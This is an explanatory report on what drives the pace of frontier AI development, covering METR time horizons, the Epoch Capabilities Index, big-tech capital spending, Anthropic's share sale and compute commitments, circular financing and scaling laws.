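# How investment, competition and the concentration of researchers set the pace of frontier AI development

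## The three drivers and how the pace of AI is measured

Frontier AI development means training AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies do it. The best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu also train large models. The lead changes often. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on a scorecard that both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

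How fast these companies advance depends largely on the money they can spend, the rivalry between them, and the small pool of researchers who know how to build such systems. Their pace also limits how much time people outside the industry have to test models, write standards and draft laws.

### Training, inference and compute

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training means adjusting those values until the function does something useful. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. They then refine the model in post-training, often using reinforcement learning, which means having it attempt problems and reinforcing whatever leads to good answers. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

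Training and inference both need compute. Compute means both the arithmetic itself, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the chips and data centres that supply it. A developer must divide its compute between serving customers and running experiments and training, and the share for experiments and training is called research compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

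AI progress depends on better methods as well as more chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If researchers find a way to match last year's model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company with three times the chips and twice the efficiency of its base year has six times the effective compute. Inference capacity can also grow faster than compute. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

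### How the drivers feed one another

Investment pays for compute, mostly through capital expenditure on chips and data centres. Researchers use part of that compute to run experiments, which lead to better methods. Compute and methods together produce a more capable model. A company that fears falling behind its rivals may spend more and release models sooner than it otherwise would.

Advances in AI also feed back into the three drivers. A more capable model brings in customers and investors, who pay for the next round of compute. Researchers have reason to go where they can run large experiments, and a team with a record of good results attracts money. A strong release shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to spend. These are all causal claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

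In a newer feedback loop, AI models help develop their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats coding agents as an input to research, alongside data, human labour and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Any of these steps can weaken. For example, extra labour adds little if experiments have to wait for chips, a bottleneck Davidson still finds plausible.

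### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures what a model can do by how long the same tasks take humans. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model would succeed half the time.

To build the measure, METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success test that a computer can apply. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

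P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve equals 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though agents usually finish them several times faster. The model succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks of that length, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, and someone who already knew it would need less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon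 Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where horizons followed similar exponential trends at quite different levels.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent growth is faster, though estimates vary. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and its January table put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are nearer four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got 4.2 months in May 2026 for METR's 80% horizon, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives four months. In a year, a one-hour horizon would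 grow to a little over 3 hours at the seven-month rate, 8 hours at the four-month rate, and 17 hours at the 89-day rate.

Some of this spread probably comes from differences in the periods, models and success rates that each estimate covers. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, after the January table. Errors in the human timings look like a smaller problem for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, varied the treatment of those timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. By comparison, four months is over a third longer than 89 days. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

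Equal multiples in time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Fast doublings in the 2-to-30-minute range would overstate the improvement.

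In May 2026, when METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the strongest models fail few. The January expansion raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, yet METR's February progress report described even this suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), a METR employee, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

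On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but judgment lagged behind coding. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

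### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's overview. A single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between the best models because they all score near the top.

Few benchmarks are useful for measuring both a 2023 model and a 2026 one, but many models have taken several benchmarks, so the method compares benchmarks through the models they have in common. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second is harder. A chain of such comparisons puts old and new models on one scale. In simplified form, a model with capability C has an expected score of 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a sets how sharply scores rise around D. An ECI value is hard to interpret by itself, so Epoch AI also publishes curves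 that convert it into expected scores on particular tests.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is one data point. Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months. That agrees with the slower estimates of METR's trend, but it is weak confirmation because the conversion comes from METR's own sample of models.

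The same month, Epoch adopted a Bayesian version of the index. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch can now estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about a point on average. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, funded the original methods paper, and some of the laboratory's researchers helped write it, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

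The most dramatic recent estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks at the company. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the earlier growth might have been unusually slow and that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

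How fast AI appears to progress can depend on the metric chosen. In November OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, as a shared yardstick for the industry. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from post-training, which perplexity does not capture.

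Neither METR's horizon nor the ECI directly measures how much useful work a model can do. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for faulty tasks and tools. Horizons projected from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. By an estimate Naam cites, experts' familiarity with their own projects might explain a tenfold gap, which still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Performance on real work is nonetheless improving too. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. But when Hong (2026) tested six models on actual Epoch assignments in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the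 top of the ECI.

### Three meanings of "pace"

So far "pace" has meant growth in capability, or how much more the best models can do after a given time. People also use the word for how often developers release models, and for how quickly people and firms adopt the models and how heavily they use them.

Anthropic's work in the second half of 2026 shows how far these measures can diverge. The company finished training three models between July and October, all still unreleased when METR reported on November 5. Capability had grown, but the models did not count as releases and the public had not adopted them. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes hard to dispute only when internal models are included. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) then lists eight launches from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between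 November 9 and 18. Someone judging the pace by launch dates would have placed the jump in November, although Anthropic's internal models had already been improving for several months.

### Time available

For anyone who has to prepare for a new capability, the useful measure is the time available between the first credible demonstration, by a developer or an outside evaluator, and wide use. A capability is in wide use when large numbers of people are using it without special permission or unusual resources.

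Turning a published security fix into an attack before the fix reaches users once required considerable expertise and time, or special access to a frontier model. In Epoch's offline tests, which Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3 did this without human input against six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The attacks failed against Chrome in the same tests, and success in a laboratory does not show that such attacks are widely used, but Epoch expects them to increase. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Such a restriction can give people more time to prepare for an ability only if open-weight models do not already have it.

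Outsiders also have a shorter interval when the first sign appears inside a company. If a developer sees a capability in July and the public learns of it in November, regulators and independent researchers lose four months, which is long enough for the time horizon to double even at the slower of the recent rates.

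## Where the money comes from and what keeps it flowing

The money for frontier AI comes from the profits of large technology companies, bonds, venture capital, suppliers who invest in their own customers, and shares sold to the public. Until 2025, the large technology companies paid for most of their data centres out of their own cash. By the third quarter of 2026, their own cash was no longer enough for three of the four largest spenders.

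### Cash from existing businesses

The four largest hyperscalers, companies that own very large cloud data centres, are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. They earn most of their cash from advertising, online shopping and software, and spend a growing share of it on chips and buildings for AI. Finance.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, puts their combined capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives just over $210 billion for the same quarter. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, and the lower figure appears to leave them out.

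Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus what it spends on property and equipment. It was negative at all four companies except Microsoft.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Capex guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion ($78.7 billion with finance leases) | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
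| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

The guidance adds up to $720–740 billion for the year. The companies had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, so the last quarter should again exceed $200 billion. They have not given figures for 2027, but Alphabet expects a significant increase and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, but that is an extrapolation. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua.

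Capital spending is an imperfect guide to how much compute the companies are adding. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reports that Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion. Chief executive Andy Jassy said the main reason was the higher cost of memory chips, so much of the extra $20 billion buys the same hardware at a higher price. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

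These businesses can be profitable and still have negative free cash flow. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in the third quarter, and its cash from operations over twelve months rose 29% to $168.3 billion. But it had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the same period, because its purchases of property and equipment grew faster. Amazon could end the outflow by building less. Until it does, it has to draw on reserves or find money elsewhere.

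### Bonds, private rounds and new shares

The companies turned to the bond market first. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and investors reportedly wanted four times as much. The large cloud company Oracle had raised $18 billion the month before. Lenders were relaxed because the borrowers had very large profits and data centres or chips usually secured the loans, according to *AI giants turn to massive debt to finance tech race*, an AFP report on Legit.ng. The interest is becoming noticeable. Amazon's quarterly bill more than tripled in a year, from $538 million to $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). Meta's long-term debt of $80.9 billion is nearly as large as its holdings of cash and securities.

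Companies without profits cannot easily borrow on such terms. OpenAI and Anthropic instead sold stakes to private investors in venture rounds, which have grown to sizes once seen only in stock markets. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

Suppliers have become investors too. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had joined 121 funding rounds in 2026 by late October, compared with 13 in all of 2022, according to figures from the data company Dealroom cited in the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026).

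Even the richest companies now sell new shares, which leaves each existing shareholder with a smaller part of the business. Alphabet increased its offerings to $84.75 billion in 2026. In October Meta announced a plan to raise $95 billion and increased it to $97.5 billion a day later, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*. The plan consists of $25 billion in common stock, about $12.5 billion in preferred shares that convert into common stock, and up to $60 billion of shares that Meta would sell gradually from 2027. Meta may well seek more money after that. Its management had already warned that it would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years, according to Newsbeast's *Ιστορική κίνηση από τη Meta* (2026).

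### Anthropic's share sale and its bills

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow of any frontier developer's, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It published them in a prospectus called a Form S-1, which it filed with US regulators on October 26, 2026 and amended several times before the sale.

Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest stock-market debut on record, at $81.3 billion. By comparison, Saudi Aramco's listing in 2019 raised $25.6 billion. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. About $79.4 billion went to the company, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026), and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

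Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists them: Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each, AMD at $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron at $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC at $500 million. All seven make chips or run cloud services. Google and AMD had promised some of this money earlier. After fees, Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two transactions.

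Investors were paying for very fast revenue growth. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The company then took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and a further $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

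Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that the company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with its valuation. Operating results are a better guide to the business's performance. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

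Its future bills are much larger than either. In the amendment of November 10 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and the infrastructure around it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) sets out when they fall due:

- $70.7 billion in the year to September 30, 2027
- $451.6 billion before the end of 2030
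- nearly all of the remaining $449 billion or so between 2031 and 2045

If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's bill, payments from October 2027 to December 2030 would average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October would not cover that, even if the company had no other costs.

Anthropic looks able to make the payments that fall due by September 2027. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). With the proceeds of the share sale, the total is about $250 billion, or three and a half times those payments. Later payments would be harder to meet if revenue stopped growing.

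Other reported totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion. They come from earlier drafts of the filing or from journalists' own sums, and some mix firm obligations with optional spending. Anthropic blacked out the total in the first public version, which left room for guesswork, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes. The $518 billion figure is still useful because Reuters, which saw a confidential draft, reported how binding it was. About 80% was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic could leave most of an arrangement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice. These reports don't show what share of the $900.9 billion is equally firm.

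### From revenue to investment and back

Better models bring in the money for more compute, but only after a delay. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it expects the revenue. It uses most of its compute for research, training and internal work, and the rest to serve customers.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with such a loop. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion. Revenue from its current models therefore more than covers the cost of running them, and the operating losses come mainly from developing the next ones.

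The accounts cannot show how much of the growth came from better models rather than from Anthropic's early focus on coding, where businesses were ready to pay, or from having more capacity to sell. Revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter as computing costs rose, so the improvement has not been steady.

Anthropic's customers can leave faster than it can cut its costs. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with the fixed payments Anthropic owes its suppliers. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly a seventh of its compute bill for the year to September 2027. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign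 multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow the gap.

Anthropic says in its filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to fall. When a company has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, leaving them idle saves little more than the cost of electricity, so cancelling a training run gives up a possible product without reducing the bill much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slower pace of development, but these contracts make slowing down more expensive for his company.

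### OpenAI's less certain numbers

OpenAI has made even larger promises, though its finances are less visible. In December 2025 it had $1.4 trillion of cloud commitments, and it forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of the revenue it expected that year. Anthropic's internal projections at the time showed a profit in 2028. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) compares the two companies. These plans and forecasts were made before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they are a poor guide to either company's current position.

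Press reports in 2026 have put OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion and near $70 billion. OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so there are no public accounts to check these figures against. Both reports could have been right when they appeared, because a run rate projects a short period's revenue over a full year and quickly goes out of date in a fast-growing company. Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October alone. The figure also depends on whether a company counts the share of sales that it passes on to partners. For now, $50–70 billion is best treated as a range. The whole range is well above the $20 billion that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected at the end of 2025, and below Anthropic's $81 billion.

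### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends much of the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are a good example because the terms are public.

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and has an option to invest $20 billion more. It has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing, in steps of $5 billion, as computing capacity reaches set milestones. In return for capacity, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference. Mint's *Explained* gives these terms.

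Suppose Amazon invests a further $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it on AWS. Amazon gets the cash back, and now has a larger stake in Anthropic and $5 billion of cloud sales. Rising cloud sales encourage investors to value Amazon more highly. Amazon also benefits when Anthropic's valuation rises. In the third quarter of 2025, it recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments. None of this is improper, and Anthropic does get real computing capacity. But an outsider who looks only at AWS's sales may take them for independent evidence of demand when Amazon itself supplied part of the money.

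Amazon's money alone cannot keep the arrangement going. Everything it has invested or might provide under these terms comes to $48 billion, less than half of Anthropic's minimum payments, so at least $62 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Suppliers' investment covers an even smaller share of Meta's recent deals. Nvidia and AMD are putting $4 billion into Meta, too little to explain why Meta agreed in February to buy about $110 billion of their products.

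Microsoft and Nvidia made a more balanced agreement with Anthropic in November 2025. Together they offered Anthropic up to $15 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the companies would increasingly be each other's customers, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

Some suppliers now take on a risk that lenders used to carry. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders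 would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion. Another agreement lets Anthropic issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments.

Such guarantees help developers without a long record of profits get equipment on credit. But if Anthropic's sales disappointed, Broadcom could lose a customer, have to pay the lenders and hold notes from a weakened company at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says that guarantees in general can lower the risk for one lender while concentrating it in the financial system.

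### Spending because rivals spend

A company ordering capacity has to guess at demand a year or more ahead. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may not have the revenue to pay if it orders too much. He said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its growth scenarios, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak.

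A developer that orders too little capacity loses business if a rival can serve the customers it turns away. If no rival had spare capacity, much of that business would wait. Each company's order therefore makes it riskier for the others to hold back, even if all of them would be more comfortable ordering less. Anthropic faces this risk with Meta, one of its largest customers, which has been looking for ways to use its own models instead.

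Jassy has defended Amazon's spending on somewhat different grounds. He told analysts in October that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He called it a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that Amazon can pay for it. His argument is about demand arriving all at once. He does not mention rivals in making it, though it would be much weaker if Amazon expected customers to wait.

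Investors add to the pressure because, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), they worry both about overspending and about companies that fall behind by spending too little. On the day of its October results, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, and chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that the company was again "leading at the frontier". Some investors expect the leader to collect most of the rewards. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, gives that as his firm's reason for investing. Customers may, however, prove less loyal to the leader than he hopes.

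These statements are reasonable evidence that executives think about competitors when they order compute, but they do not show how much of the spending would disappear without competition. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, says the company still has more demand than it can supply, and a company in that position would want to build regardless of what its rivals did.

### Is it a bubble?

The case for calling the boom a bubble is that companies are building for revenue that may not come, and increasingly with other people's money. If it doesn't come, the losses would spread from shareholders to lenders, then to chip makers and power companies. Circular deals make the revenue harder to judge. Many customers are also unsure what they are getting. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Altman called corporate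 concern over AI costs the fairest criticism of AI so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Defenders of the spending usually cite sales. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39% at AWS and 48% at Azure, and it more than doubled at Google Cloud. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) also reports a survey of 180 technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. None planned to cut their AI budget over the next year, and 73% expected to raise it.

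Both parts of the reply are somewhat weaker than they look. Some of the cloud revenue comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. The survey took place between May and July, before the autumn's doubts, and it asked about budgets rather than which models companies would buy. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models as AI costs exceeded their budgets. Their companies could spend as much on AI as before and still give less of it to Anthropic or OpenAI.

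Demand for computing capacity looks solid for now, since cloud providers report that they cannot meet all of it. It is less clear that frontier developers will keep enough of the income from AI to pay for commitments that run into the 2040s. They could fall short even if AI proves as useful as its supporters expect.

### Where the loop can break

When a company's free cash flow is negative, its plans begin to depend on the sentiment of outside investors. That sentiment worsened in late October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, the worst trading day in its history, and lost about $500 billion in value. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it reported results later that day. Finance.ua puts the total loss of market value among the large technology companies at nearly $900 billion.

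Heavy spending was only part of the reason. Google's search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI answers were replacing searches that carry advertising. Amazon's forecast for the holiday season was weak. Microsoft had also spent heavily, but it beat expectations and its shares rose about 4% in extended trading. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes these mixed results. Investors seem to tolerate very high capital spending while the rest of the business is doing well. Doubts about advertising are a problem for Alphabet because that business pays for its data centres.

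Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers ran from November 6 to 12, and 169 managers with $461 billion of assets answered the global questions. A record net 38% (the share who agreed minus the share who thought the opposite) thought companies were overinvesting, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. The share expecting at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut in the next six months rose to 52%, from 30% in October. Only 16% wanted companies to raise capex. Managers most often named an AI bubble (34%) as the greatest of the unlikely but severe risks to markets, followed by a credit failure at a hyperscaler (31%), according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*.

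The managers had also made their largest monthly cut to holdings of technology shares since 2006, yet more of them still had an above-average holding than a below-average one. Morgan Stanley's strategists, by contrast, thought the spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Six days after the survey closed, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price than it had proposed. Investors were evidently worried about capex in general but still keen to own the company with the fastest-growing revenue.

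A loss of investor confidence in AI can affect a developer even if its own investors keep funding it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build data centres. If that finance becomes scarce or more expensive, capacity that Anthropic has already contracted for may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. The effect on models would be delayed because orders are placed 12 to 18 months ahead, so a cut in new orders in early 2027 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028.

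## How spending on compute becomes more capable models

Money committed to compute takes months or years to affect a model. Suppliers have to make the chips, build a data center with enough electricity, and install the hardware. The developer then runs experiments, trains a model and begins serving it to customers. The gain in capability from that spending depends on how fast models improve with compute, how much compute a dollar buys, and how much of that compute goes to research.

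### From a chip order to a finished model

Construction usually takes longest. A gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Chips then arrive in batches. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where the money went. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, for Anthropic to lease. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. By summer 2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement, they expect to have paid out around $24 billion, which would leave nearly a third of the money for racks that arrive later.

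Chips also have to be installed after they are delivered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that this took CoreWeave, a cloud company, about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Training can then take months. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The model was released in early 2025.

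Some of these steps overlap, so adding up their durations would overstate the delay. Anthropic's lead time is 12 to 18 months, so a model that earns revenue in November 2026 relies largely on capacity the company bought between May and November 2025, before it had the customers who would use it.

Renting a finished data centre is faster than building one. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic's compute bill rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second, based on figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But a rental like this only moves capacity from one company to another, so the industry as a whole still has to wait for new chips and buildings.

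### The scaling law

A language model's error falls in a predictable way as its developer trains it with more compute. Researchers measure this error as loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next fragment of text. A common form of the relationship is:

L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find k and α by fitting the curve to the losses of trained models. The curve is called a power law because it raises compute to a fixed power.

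Because the exponent α is small, even modest improvements require much more compute. If α were 0.1, for example, cutting the removable part of the error by 10% would require 2.9 times as much compute. A second 10% cut would bring the total to 8.2 times the original amount, and halving the removable part would require 1,024 times. A developer that wants the same percentage improvement every year must multiply its compute by the same factor every year. Unless chips become cheaper or methods improve, its spending must also grow exponentially.

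Lower loss doesn't directly show how much more useful a model has become. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked instead at how METR's time horizon changes with compute, using two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but were trained with nearly the same methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The time horizon rose roughly as compute to the power of 0.454, which implies that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute and a tenfold increase takes about 160 times.

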